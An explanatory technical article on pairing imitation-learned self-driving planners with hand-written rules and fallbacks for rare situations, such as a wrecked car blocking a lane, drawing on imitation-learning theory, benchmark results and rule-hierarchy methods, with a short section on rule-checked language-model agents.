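# Combining imitation learning with rule-based priors for situations outside the training data

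## Imitation learning, rules and unfamiliar situations

Imitation learning trains a machine to act as human experts did in recorded situations. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, date its first use in driving to ALVINN, a 1989 system that turned sensor readings into steering and followed rural roads. Imitation learning is now a common way to build the decision-making part of a self-driving car. A car trained this way tends to drive well in situations with many recordings and can behave erratically in those with few. One remedy is to put hand-written rules alongside the learned component, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and stopping at red lights. But rules also have gaps, sometimes in the same rare situations that the recordings lack.

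### Planners and trajectories

The planner is the component that decides what the vehicle does next. In the system of Vitelli and colleagues, which drove a real car in San Francisco, it receives the recent positions of the car and everyone around it, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the intended route. It outputs a trajectory, which is a series of future states at equal time intervals, each giving the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration, curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Because a trajectory includes times, two cars that trace the same curve around a parked van, one at walking pace and one at 60 km/h, follow different trajectories. The car drives only the first stretch of each trajectory before the planner issues another.

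Suppose a crashed car blocks the lane ahead, and a solid line separates this lane from oncoming traffic. The planner can continue at speed, stop behind the wreck, or cross the line and pass slowly. Continuing would cause a second crash. Stopping is safe for the moment but may leave the car stuck there for an hour. A competent driver would probably check that the other lane was clear and then pass slowly, but that plan appears to break a traffic rule.

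### Learning from recordings

To train a planner by imitation, engineers cut recorded driving into short scenes. The scene up to some moment is the question, and what the human driver did over the next few seconds is the answer. A neural network then adjusts its parameters until its answers lie close to the recorded ones. Vitelli and colleagues minimised this sum over the time steps t of a trajectory:

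L = Σ ( ‖pₜ − p̂ₜ‖₁ + α‖kₜ‖₂ + β‖jₜ‖₂ )

Here pₜ is the position and heading that the network predicts, and p̂ₜ is the recorded one. The other two terms discourage sharp curvature k and jerk j, with weights α and β that the engineers choose. This approach treats driving as a prediction problem, and predictions usually improve with more data. When the training set grew from 5 hours to 300, the average error four seconds ahead fell from 2.52 metres to 1.18.

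That sum has no term for collisions or traffic law, so an error of half a metre towards the kerb adds as much to it as an error of half a metre towards a cyclist. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024) point out in *RuleFuser* that teaching the rules directly from recordings would be awkward, because the network would need examples of drivers breaking them as well as keeping them.

Researchers test separately whether a planner resembles a human driver and whether it drives well. An open-loop test compares the planner's trajectories with the recording without carrying them out. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car, so its actions affect what it meets next. Small errors can compound until the car is in a situation that the training data never contained, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes. The two scores can differ widely. In *Parting with Misconceptions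 about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran both tests on nuPlan, a benchmark that pairs 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. A small network trained to forecast the driver's motion scored 86 out of 100 open-loop and between 50 and 54 closed-loop. A simple rule-based planner scored 38 open-loop and 76 to 77 closed-loop.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) reports that crashed vehicles appear "rarely, if at all" in real driving datasets. *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a count of about 20 million nuPlan scenarios, most of them simple, with a small share of complex and rare ones. The recordings do contain cars that stop in queues and at red lights, and those cars eventually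 move off. A network trained on them may well wait behind a crashed car as if it will move off too. It may also do something worse, since the training never penalised any particular mistake in this situation.

Collecting the missing examples is hard. It would be unethical, for instance, to stage a child running into traffic to record the emergency stop. Adding more ordinary driving may not help either. *SAH-Drive* (2025) discusses STR2, a learned planner that reached the top of the ordinary nuPlan test after its developers used a larger model and more data. On interPlan, a set of 80 rare or highly interactive scenes that Hallgarten and colleagues built by altering nuPlan recordings, STR2 scored only slightly above a rule-based planner. *SAH-Drive* attributes this to the lack of such scenes in the training data.

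### Driving by written rules

A rule-based planner chooses its trajectory by hand-written rules and scores, without training on demonstrations. The best-known example is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a car-following formula more than twenty years old. It keeps to the centre of the lane and sets the acceleration at each instant:

dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s₀/s)² ]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s₀ the safety margin, and a the greatest acceleration allowed, while δ controls how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. Behind a wreck, the last term grows as the gap closes, and the car brakes. At a standstill, the formula gives zero acceleration when s equals s₀, so the car stays stopped at its safety margin until the wreck is cleared.

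Dauner and colleagues built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on top of this formula. It generates fifteen trajectories from five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three lateral positions (the lane centre and one metre to either side). It forecasts that every other road user will keep a constant velocity, simulates all fifteen trajectories, and scores them for rule compliance, progress and comfort. The car follows the highest-scoring trajectory unless it would lead to a collision within two seconds, in which case the car brakes hard. PDM-Closed works very well in ordinary traffic, where it scored 92 to 93 closed-loop. But when a wreck fully blocks the lane, it stops behind the wreck, because moving one metre sideways is not enough to get around it.

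A planner that generates the slow pass may still have to reject it. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter in the German volume *Autonomes Fahren*, discusses a nearly identical case. If engineers encode the lane boundary as an absolute constraint, the car stops at the obstacle and is "unable to move", and the two together form a larger obstacle for everyone behind. If they encode the boundary as a cost, the car can cross it when the alternatives cost more. The chapter also warns that where the road does not normally allow passing, the car may be unable to see oncoming traffic in time, in which case lowering the cost of crossing the line would be wrong however long the car has waited.

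Rule 129 of the British Highway Code, reproduced in the driving bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, forbids drivers to cross a solid white line but lets them do so to pass a stationary vehicle, if necessary and if the road is clear. If an engineer encodes only the prohibition, the car will get stuck where the law would let it pass. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that where the law has no such exception, an automated vehicle should break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. By that standard, a car that has stopped safely behind a stationary vehicle would have no grounds to cross the line, because it has already avoided the collision. Engineers usually handle such conflicts by ranking the rules, so that a more important rule can override a less important one.

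Both learned and rule-based planners did poorly at the ten accident sites among the interPlan scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues tested five learned planners and three rule-based ones, none of which had trained on such scenes. Seven scored zero, and the learned planner DTPP scored 18 out of 100. The benchmark gives zero to a car that gets stuck behind the obstacle as well as to one that crashes, and PDM-Closed scored zero because it stopped. At accident sites the benchmark deducts no points for driving on the wrong side of the road, so that did not lower the scores. Two years later, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, again recorded zero for PDM-Closed, and also zero for a newer learned planner with rule-based post-processing. A system that chose between the two planners' proposals moment by moment scored 29.80. Ten scenes are too few to make the exact figure reliable, but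 it is far from competent driving.

### Unfamiliar and unforeseen

An unfamiliar situation is one that the training data covers thinly or not at all. The technical term is "out-of-distribution", but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has not agreed on a precise definition. They describe two ways a robot can end up in such a situation. Conditions may change between training and use, as when engineers train a delivery drone's vision on daytime images and then fly it at night. Or conditions may stay the same, but the robot meets something too rare to appear in a finite set of recordings, as when a self-driving car comes across a wreck on a street where it has trained.

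Patrikar and colleagues studied a change of conditions by training a planner on driving in Boston and testing it in Singapore, then the reverse. The cities differ in road layout, traffic density and which side of the road people drive on. But how unfamiliar a scene is depends more on the situation than on the city. A car going straight along its lane behaves much the same in both, so plenty of scenes in the new city resemble the training data.

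People also call such situations "unforeseen", which can mean that the training data lacks them or that the people who wrote the rules failed to anticipate them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) similarly distinguishes a system's ability to handle what it has not met before from its ability to handle what neither it nor its developer has met. In driving, a situation can be unforeseen in one sense but not the other. A child running out from behind a bus may be missing from the recordings, yet any rule-writer will have thought of it. Conversely, Patrikar and colleagues' rule-based planner had trouble with ordinary traffic. It assumed that other vehicles hold a constant velocity, so it sometimes moved off too slowly for a car coming up behind, and its plan led to a rear-end collision. The recordings contained many accelerating cars, and in Boston the planner trained on them collided less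 often.

The recordings may contain no crashes, and the rules may contain no exception for the wreck beside the solid line. In that case, handing control from the learned planner to the rules is not in itself an improvement, because the rules have no better basis for deciding what to do. Rules help when the people who wrote them anticipated something that the recordings lack.

### What "prior" means

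Strictly, a prior is a probability distribution held before seeing the data. For the three plans at the wreck, an engineer might start by assigning 5% to continuing at speed, 60% to stopping and 35% to passing slowly. The engineer then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to adjust those figures as relevant observations come in. The starting figures hardly affect the result when thousands of drivers have been recorded in comparable scenes, but they determine it entirely when none have.

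Patrikar and colleagues use "prior" in this sense. Their rule-based planner scores each candidate trajectory and converts the scores into a prior, and a neural network estimates how much training data supports each candidate in the current scene. That estimate is the evidence, and more evidence moves the result further from the rules.

In its loose sense, a prior is any default that designers build in. Dauner and colleagues write of "simple rule-based priors" and give the example of a map search that selects which lane to follow. This kind of prior involves no probability, and an engineer has to edit the code to change it, however many recordings are added. In the case of the wreck, a prior in the strict sense against crossing solid lines would weaken if the recordings showed many drivers safely crossing them to pass wrecks, while a built-in ban would stay in force.

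### Where rules can enter

Rules can enter a learned driving system at three points:

- During training, engineers add a penalty for breaking rules to the quantity that the network minimises.
- As a prior, the rules supply starting preferences among candidate plans, which the system blends with the learned planner's output.
- At run time, a rule-based check inspects each plan that the learned planner proposes and, if the plan fails, changes it or substitutes another.

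The fallback is the behaviour that takes over when the system does not trust the learned planner's proposal. *SafetyNet* switches to it abruptly. When a trajectory fails a check, the car instead follows the most similar acceptable one from a set of trajectories that keep speed, keep distance or stop. *RuleFuser* shifts gradually, giving the rules more influence as the training data provides less evidence. Le Large and colleagues add emergency braking for when every proposal fails. At the wreck, a run-time check can easily reject the plan to continue at speed, but it can select the slow pass only if a planner has included that trajectory among the candidates.

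## Deciding whether a learned planner needs rules behind it

A rule-based fallback takes work to build, and it can make a good planner worse by taking over at the wrong moment. The general case for having one rests on three premises:

1. The learned planner gets worse in unfamiliar situations.
2. The rules remain valid in those situations.
3. An acceptable action exists there, and the system can find it in time.

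If all three conditions hold, handing over to the rules should help. Any of them can fail, and sometimes two fail in the same scene. At the wreck beside the solid line, the learned planner has little relevant training data, but a strict ban on crossing the line is the wrong rule, and PDM-Closed has no trajectory that gets past the wreck.

### Compounding error

A learned planner may get worse partly because its small errors compound. Expert drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so recordings contain few examples of steering back from it, and a planner that drifts a little tends to drift further.

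Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the planner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then

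J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost. The probability of departing from the expert at some point is at most εT. After that, the planner may pay the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds, so T = 1,000, and errs once in a thousand decisions, so ε = 0.001. If each error added a cost of 1 and had no effect on later steps, the expected extra cost would be εT = 1. The bound is εT² = 1,000, which is the maximum possible cost over 1,000 steps, so it guarantees nothing. For the bound to be 1, the planner could err only once in a million decisions.

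That is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. If this planner cannot recover from an error and every later step counts as lost, it completes 37% of its runs without a mistake and loses an average of about 368 of the 1,000 steps in each run.

Most driving errors can be corrected. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost falls to uεT if a single departure can never add more than u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 5, the planner above would lose 5 steps instead of 1,000. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations the planner itself gets into, which recordings of experts do not cover. The paper's remedy, DAgger, collects the missing data. The learned planner drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken, and engineers add those examples to the training set, retrain, and repeat the process several times.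 The method worked in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where early mistakes hurt nobody, but using it on a public road would mean letting a half-trained planner drift off course.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that learning from recordings alone can do much better than the squared bound suggests. They measure the share of drives on which the planner ever departs from the expert. Both follow the same path until the first departure, so this share is the same whichever of them is driving. The analysis therefore avoids the extra factor of T, which came from moving from the expert's situations to the planner's own.

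Their planner trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the action that the expert took. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall in expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded drives, R is the maximum total reward for a drive, and |Π| is the number of policies (ways of mapping situations to actions) that the planner could learn. The length of the drive does not appear in the bound. Suppose a drive earns 1 if it ends without a crash and 0 otherwise, the planner chooses among a million policies, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.014, so the planner's crash-free rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether a drive lasts 100 steps or 1,000. A real network can represent far more than a million policies,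 so this figure only illustrates the formula.

The result holds only if the expert's policy is among those the planner could learn, the planner uses the same parameters at every step, and R stays fixed. If the parameters differ between steps, |Π| grows with the length of the drive. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, and the bound grows too, but only in proportion. Experts who vary their behaviour, as human drivers do, require more data, and in the worst case the number of drives needed again grows with the square of the length of a drive.

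Steering poses a harder problem because both analyses treat agreement with the expert as all or nothing, while a steering angle is continuous. A network that outputs 2.001 degrees when the expert chose 2 counts as disagreeing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner's average distance from the expert shrinks as 1/n while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. In that case ε equals 1, which makes the earlier bounds uninformative. Rounding angles into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can compound.

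They go on to prove that for some tasks with continuous actions, the cost of running the learned policy is at least a constant times

min( 1.05^T · εₙ , 1/(ML²) )

In this formula, εₙ is the average error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own situations with n recordings, while L and M limit how sharply the policy may respond to a change in its inputs. The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps, reaching about 131 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200, although the second term caps the total. The tasks look harmless because the expert is smooth and consistent and the physical system is stable, so a small disturbance dies away without any control input.

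The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady one system and destabilise the other, and the recordings are too sparse to show which system the learner has. Leaving the controls alone would be stable in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore fails in one of them. Engineers who know how the system responds can rule out the destabilising policies, which removes the problem. A car maker knows fairly well how its own car responds to the steering wheel, but much less about how the driver behind will respond when the car brakes.

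| Result | Actions | Main conditions | Growth of extra cost with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Exact match with the expert is possible | A fixed error rate per step | Up to the square of the length |
| Foster and colleagues | Exact match is possible | Logarithmic loss, a consistent expert whose policy the planner could learn, shared parameters, a fixed ceiling on total reward | None (proportional to length if every step earns reward) |
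| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous | Unknown system response, smooth and simple policies, recordings of the expert only | Exponential in the worst cases, up to a cap |

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices avoid the exponential result. The first is to predict several actions at once and carry them all out before observing again, which works if the system is stable by itself. A driving planner already predicts a whole trajectory, but a car that follows only the first stretch before replanning loses some of this benefit. The second is to add random noise to the controls while the expert is demonstrating, so that the recordings include corrections. This doesn't require repeated labelling by an expert, and it also works for systems that are unstable without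 control, as long as the expert can stabilize them.

Compounding error is therefore a real risk for a planner that outputs continuous controls, but it isn't inevitable. At the wreck, the bigger problem is that the guarantees against compounding error compare the planner with the expert only on average, over drives like the recorded ones. A planner can meet them and still be useless in rare situations. If one drive in 100,000 meets a wreck, a planner that crashes at every wreck loses only 0.001 percentage points on average, far less than the 1.4 that the bound allowed.

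### Causal confusion

A planner can also fail because it has learned the wrong cue. Suppose the training images show a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Because the lamp stays lit while the driver keeps braking, a network can predict braking very accurately from the lamp. When the network is driving, though, the lamp lights only after the network has braked, so a network that relies on the lamp has no cue to start braking. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found this kind of error in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. A planner with access to more information could perform worse, because that information included more misleading cues.

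*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) deliberately creates the problem in a task where a robot arm passes a cube from one gripper to another. During training, six irrelevant cubes sit on the table, always in the same colours and positions. A policy that bases its movements on those cubes can fail when they change, even though the task is the same.

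A network that waits behind a wrecked car as if it were in a queue may be relying on a similar cue, the movement of the car in front. If so, training it on more recordings of queues would only strengthen that reliance. De Haan and colleagues instead let the learner test which cues to rely on, either by acting in the environment or by asking an expert about chosen situations. Both methods require more than a fixed set of recordings.

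### Whether the rules remain valid

The best reason to expect rules to work in unfamiliar situations is that they depend on few quantities. The Intelligent Driver Model uses the car's speed, its target speed and the gap ahead. For the same values, it outputs the same acceleration whether the car is behind a wreck or a delivery van, in Boston or Singapore. A network takes in the whole scene, so an unusual value anywhere in its input can affect its output.

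But those few quantities still have to be right. A rule to keep two metres from obstacles doesn't help with an obstacle the cameras have missed. On the delivery drone that flies at night with vision trained on daytime images, the learned planner and the rules would both use the same bad measurements, so the rules would provide no independent protection.

Rules also contain assumptions about the physical world. By the formula v²/2a, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 50 km/h in about 12 metres. On ice, where it might manage only 1.5, it needs about 64, so a check that assumes dry-road braking would approve a following distance that leads to a crash. Assumptions about other people are even less reliable. The rule-based planner in *RuleFuser* forecasts that others will keep a constant velocity, which contributed to its poor collision record in Boston.

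A rule can also be wrong for the situation, like the ban on crossing the line. So whether a rule remains valid depends on the rule and on what is unfamiliar about the situation. A limit on how close the car may come to a solid object will still hold in most new scenes if perception works, but a rule that depends on predicting what other drivers will do may fail even in ordinary traffic.

### Whether an acceptable action exists

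Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, set out a definition of a safe action that they draw from robotics. Let s be the present state, S_safe the set of acceptable states, and f(s, a, ξ) the state that follows when the system takes action a and the world contributes a disturbance ξ. The safe actions are

A_safe(s) = { a : f(s, a, ξ) ∈ S_safe for every ξ in Ξ }

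where Ξ contains all the disturbances that the designers choose to guard against. If this set is never empty, a system that starts in an acceptable state can always remain in one.

If Ξ includes every movement that other road users could physically make, it includes an oncoming car swerving across at any moment, so on a two-way road the safe set is often empty. Designers therefore have to leave some possible movements out of Ξ, and any guarantee covers only the movements they include.

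The set of acceptable actions can also become empty because the system acts too late. Suppose a child steps out from behind a bus, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 12 metres to stop even if it brakes at once, so if it has no room to swerve, it has no acceptable action left. At 40 km/h it would have stopped in under 8 metres. The car needed to slow down beside the bus, before anything unusual had happened. A rule limiting speed near parked buses would make it do this, but a fallback that waits for an unfamiliar scene would activate too late.

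The system can choose an acceptable action only if it generates that action as a candidate. A larger set than PDM-Closed's fifteen candidates would be more likely to include the slow pass around the wreck, but would take longer to simulate and score while the car is driving.

### When handing over pays

Even when the rules are valid and an action is available, the fallback must prevent more failures than its false alarms cause. Suppose 1% of scenes are unfamiliar, and that in them the learned planner fails 10% of the time and the rules 4%. A switch that detects every such scene prevents 6 failures in 10,000 scenes. Now suppose it also switches to the rules in 5% of familiar scenes, where the rules fail one percentage point more often than the learned planner. That adds about 5 failures, so the switch prevents only about 1 failure in 10,000 scenes overall.

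These figures are invented, but the comparison applies to any real system. Rules help most when they far outperform the learned planner in unfamiliar scenes and the switch to them rarely triggers in familiar ones. Improving the learned planner in unfamiliar scenes reduces what the fallback can add, so alternatives to a fallback are worth serious consideration.

### More data

The simplest alternative to adding rules is to record more driving. This helps, but collecting enough examples of rare events takes a lot of driving. If a car meets a fully blocked lane once in 100,000 km, engineers need 100 million km of recordings to collect a thousand examples. Vitelli and colleagues found that collisions fell only slowly as they added data.

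Training a planner on a well-chosen part of the data can work better than training it on all of the data. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of over 100,000 miles driven in San Francisco by cars of the self-driving company Waymo. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which ten-second segments would lead to a collision or near miss if a planner drove them again in simulation. A planner that imitated all 6.4 million training segments collided or left the road in 9.74% of the hardest test scenes. When trained on only the 400,000 segments in the hardest tenth, it did so in 5.79%. With only the hardest 1%, about 40,000 segments, the figure rose to 7.66%, presumably because too little data was left to learn ordinary driving from.

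Better selection of training data still depends on someone having recorded the situation. A planner trained on many examples of a hazard is likely to handle it better, but no training score guarantees that it will handle the next one correctly.

### Adding rewards to imitation

Lu and colleagues went on to combine imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a planner drives in simulation, receives a numerical reward for what happens and adjusts itself to earn more. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

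E[ Σ γᵗR ] + λ · E[ log π(a|s) ]

The first term is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less because γ is below 1. The second increases with the probability the planner gives to the action a that the human took in situation s, and λ sets the weight of this term. Both terms guide the planner in situations with many recordings, but only the reward guides it in situations with none.

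The reward only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, or for leaving the road. The planner learns everything else about good driving by imitation. The penalty for being close to another vehicle is the shortfall from one metre, so a car 40 centimetres away loses 0.6. The penalty at the road edge is similar and reaches its maximum of 2 once the car is a metre past the edge.

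The table gives results for planners trained on the hardest tenth of the data. Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to the human driver's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation practised in simulation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
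| Imitation and reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The study's reported improvement of over 38% is the drop in failure rate from 4.21% to 2.59% in the hardest scenes. Over all scenes, BC-SAC covered noticeably less distance than MGAIL and failed slightly more often, though the gap in failures is within the variation between training runs. In a separate test, a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the planner less safe.

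BC-SAC's reward is itself a set of hand-written rules, so someone still has to write them, and the planner improves mainly at what those rules cover. Lu and colleagues sorted 80 sampled failures, 40 from BC-SAC and 40 from MGAIL. BC-SAC had left the road twice and MGAIL eight times. But the reward has no rule about lanes, and BC-SAC had caused seven collisions by entering another lane badly, while MGAIL had caused none. In another fifteen cases, against six for MGAIL, a simulated vehicle hit the BC-SAC car after the car had departed from the recorded path. The other vehicles in this simulator replay their recordings and cannot react, so real drivers might have braked in some of these cases.

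A car that waits forever a metre from the wreck would fully satisfy this reward. More generally, training changes how likely the planner is to do the right thing but does not prevent it from doing the wrong one. Lu and colleagues describe a rule-based fallback as compatible with their method, which fits the results in the table, where even the best planner failed in about one in forty of the hardest scenes.

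### Teaching the rules during training

Hydra-MDP, a 2024 planner from Nvidia and several universities, learns from rules as well as from human drivers. It chooses from a fixed set of several thousand trajectories. Before training, a simulation scores the trajectories in each recorded scene for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The network then learns to predict those scores, along with how close each trajectory is to the human's. When driving, it picks the trajectory with the best combined predicted score.

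This avoids the problem Patrikar and colleagues raised, that recordings contain few examples of drivers breaking the rules. The human took only one trajectory in each scene, but the simulation can score thousands of others, including ones that hit something. The network also learns what is wrong with a bad trajectory, which it can't learn from imitation alone.

But on the road, the network predicts the results of the rules rather than applying them. In an unfamiliar scene, it may predict that a trajectory is free of collisions when a direct geometric check would show that it hits the wreck. Training with the rules has improved the planner, but its predictions are still least reliable in the kinds of scenes that are rare in the training data.

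### Self-play without human data

A planner can also learn without human recordings, through self-play. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes self-play as a single policy controlling every vehicle in a simulated scene. Hundreds or thousands of scenes run at the same time, and the policy updates whenever they have produced enough experience. It learns from a reward, as in BC-SAC, but without the imitation term. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that this creates a curriculum nobody has to design, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy and the interactions become harder.

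Gigaflow is the best-known driving system of this kind. Le Large and colleagues report that, although it learned without human examples, it scored 93.8 on the nuPlan test in which other vehicles react, about the same as PDM-Closed achieves in ordinary traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites another result, that Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. The paper also describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with public software, which did not reach its performance.

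Self-play weakens the case for rules because a simulator can block a lane as often as its designers like, so the planner can become familiar with wrecks during training. The unfamiliar situations are then the ones the simulator never generates. *TerraZero* notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps with vehicles that all obey the same dynamics, which leaves out much of what real streets contain.

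The other difficulty is that the policy drove its 3 million kilometres among copies of itself, and copies can develop habits that suit each other but not a human driver. For example, two copies might learn to pass through a narrow gap at speed because each reliably holds its line. *SPACeR* (2025) lists departure from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since such policies may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It rewards the policy for resembling a model trained on human driving, which makes the method depend on recorded driving again.

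According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), running self-play directly on large image-based driving networks takes too much computation. The paper instead combines self-play with DAgger and then adapts the result to real images.

All of these alternatives can make the learned planner fail less often, and a fallback is a poor substitute for them. But none of them checks the trajectory the car is about to follow, which remains the main argument for keeping some rules at run time. The argument is strongest for rules that need few measurements and little forecasting.

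### How far the argument extends beyond vehicles

The argument carries over fairly well to many other robots. An arm bolted to a workbench can usually stop where it is, and engineers know its reach and strength. Stopping is harder for a drone, because it can hover only until its battery runs low.

Language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to say or which software tool to use, fit less well. Compounding error may be a smaller problem for them because they choose among a finite set of words and word fragments and commonly train on the logarithmic loss, conditions that Foster and colleagues rely on. In their simplified experiments with text generation, performance depended little on length, though the results were less clear than for the walking robot and the video game they also tested.

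The difficulty lies with the other premises. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that systems built on such models typically lack "certified operating regions" (conditions in which designers can show that the system is reliable), verified fallbacks, and exact conditions for switching to those fallbacks. A car can measure its distance from a wall, but there is no comparable measure of how far a conversation is from going wrong.

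Ramnauth and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes a reply and a separate observer scores it against written rules before the user sees it. One rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50, with a tolerance of 0.05, when the user seems frustrated. The observer therefore accepts a reply that scores 0.47 but rejects one that scores 0.21. After a rejection, the model must try again or use a prepared response. They used versions of this system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because the scores are estimates and the social norms behind them are hard to define.

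It is also unclear what the prepared response should be. Suppose a user tells a mental-health agent that nobody would care if they disappeared. A simple filter would not catch a reply advising them to rest and think about it tomorrow, yet that advice could do serious harm. Refusing to answer could also do harm, whereas a car can often stop and wait safely, at least for a while.

The argument is stronger for agents with a narrow set of tools. If an agent tries to delete records from a database, a monitor can block the command and leave the records unchanged. Ramnauth and colleagues describe existing systems that check each proposed action against a policy fixed in advance. People must write precise specifications for those systems by hand, which takes more work as the agent's range of tasks widens.

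## Writing the rules and ranking plans by them

A planner that compares thousands of trajectories can use a rule only if it can compute how well each trajectory follows that rule. Engineers therefore have to write every rule as a formula. They also have to decide which rules take priority when no trajectory follows them all.

### From a sentence to a number

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A formula combines comparisons, such as "the gap exceeds 2 metres", with operators for time, mainly "always" and "eventually". Each formula assigns a trajectory a number called the robustness, ρ, which is positive if the trajectory keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The further ρ is from zero, the wider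 the margin by which the rule is kept or broken.

For a comparison at a single moment, the robustness ρ is the margin. "Always" takes the smallest margin along the trajectory, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose the gap to a wreck is 5 metres, then 3.5, then 2.4. The rule "the gap always exceeds 2 metres" has a robustness of 0.4. If the last gap were 1.7 metres, the robustness would be −0.3.

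The operators can also nest, which allows rules about duration. A stop-sign rule might require the car's speed to drop below 0.1 m/s at some moment and stay there for a full second, so a car that pauses for only 0.6 seconds fails. To score a plan against this rule, the planner finds the worst margin in the one-second window after each moment, then takes the best of those results.

### One number for a whole plan

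A rule hierarchy puts the rules in order of importance, from 1 to N. A plan that keeps all of them has rank 1, and a plan that breaks only the least important has rank 2. With three rules, a plan that keeps only the first has rank 4 and still beats a plan that keeps the other two, which has rank 5. The formula that Veer and colleagues give is equivalent to

rank = 1 + Σ 2^(N−i), summed over the broken rules i

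Searching for the best rank directly could mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every combination of kept and broken rules, which is 128 problems for seven rules. Veer and colleagues avoid this with a single reward that puts plans in the same order:

R = Σ ( a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N )

Here step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the plan keeps rule i and 0 if it breaks it. The constant a must exceed 2, so that each rule outweighs all the lower-ranked ones combined. With a = 2.01 and three rules, the weights are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A plan that keeps only the first rule scores 8.12 from these weights, and one that keeps only the other two scores 6.05. The second term is the average robustness, which separates plans of equal rank. The method scales each ρ to lie between −a/2 and a/2, so this term can change the gap between two plans by at most 2.01, which is less than the 2.07 between these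 two.

To improve a plan by small adjustments, the planner needs a reward that changes smoothly, so the researchers replace the step function with a steep S-shaped curve. This weakens the guarantee when a rule is barely kept or barely broken. At a steepness of 30, the value they use to illustrate the function, a rule kept with a robustness of 0.01 receives 57% of its weight, and one broken by 0.01 receives 43%. Two plans just on either side of the threshold can therefore be ranked in the wrong order.

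Their planner considers two accelerations and three steering angles at each of five steps, which gives 7,776 candidate trajectories. It picks the one with the highest reward and refines it in ten rounds of small adjustments, all in about a tenth of a second. In a simple highway simulator, the car came upon a stationary vehicle in its lane. It stopped if it was going slowly enough. Otherwise, it moved into the next lane if there was a gap and onto the shoulder if there was none. The researchers changed no settings between these scenes. But there were only two other vehicles, and the planner knew in advance how they would move.

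### The crashed car under two lists of rules

Patrikar and colleagues use the same kind of hierarchy in *RuleFuser*, where the scores later become a prior over candidate plans. Their seven rules, from most to least important, are:

1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay within the drivable area.
3. Follow traffic lights.
4. Follow the speed limit.
5. Make forward progress.
6. Stay near the planned route.
7. Stay aligned with the planned route.

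At the wreck, continuing at speed breaks rule 1, and stopping breaks rule 5. Passing slowly breaks rules 6 and 7 while the car is off its route, and also rule 2 if the map excludes the oncoming lane from the drivable area.

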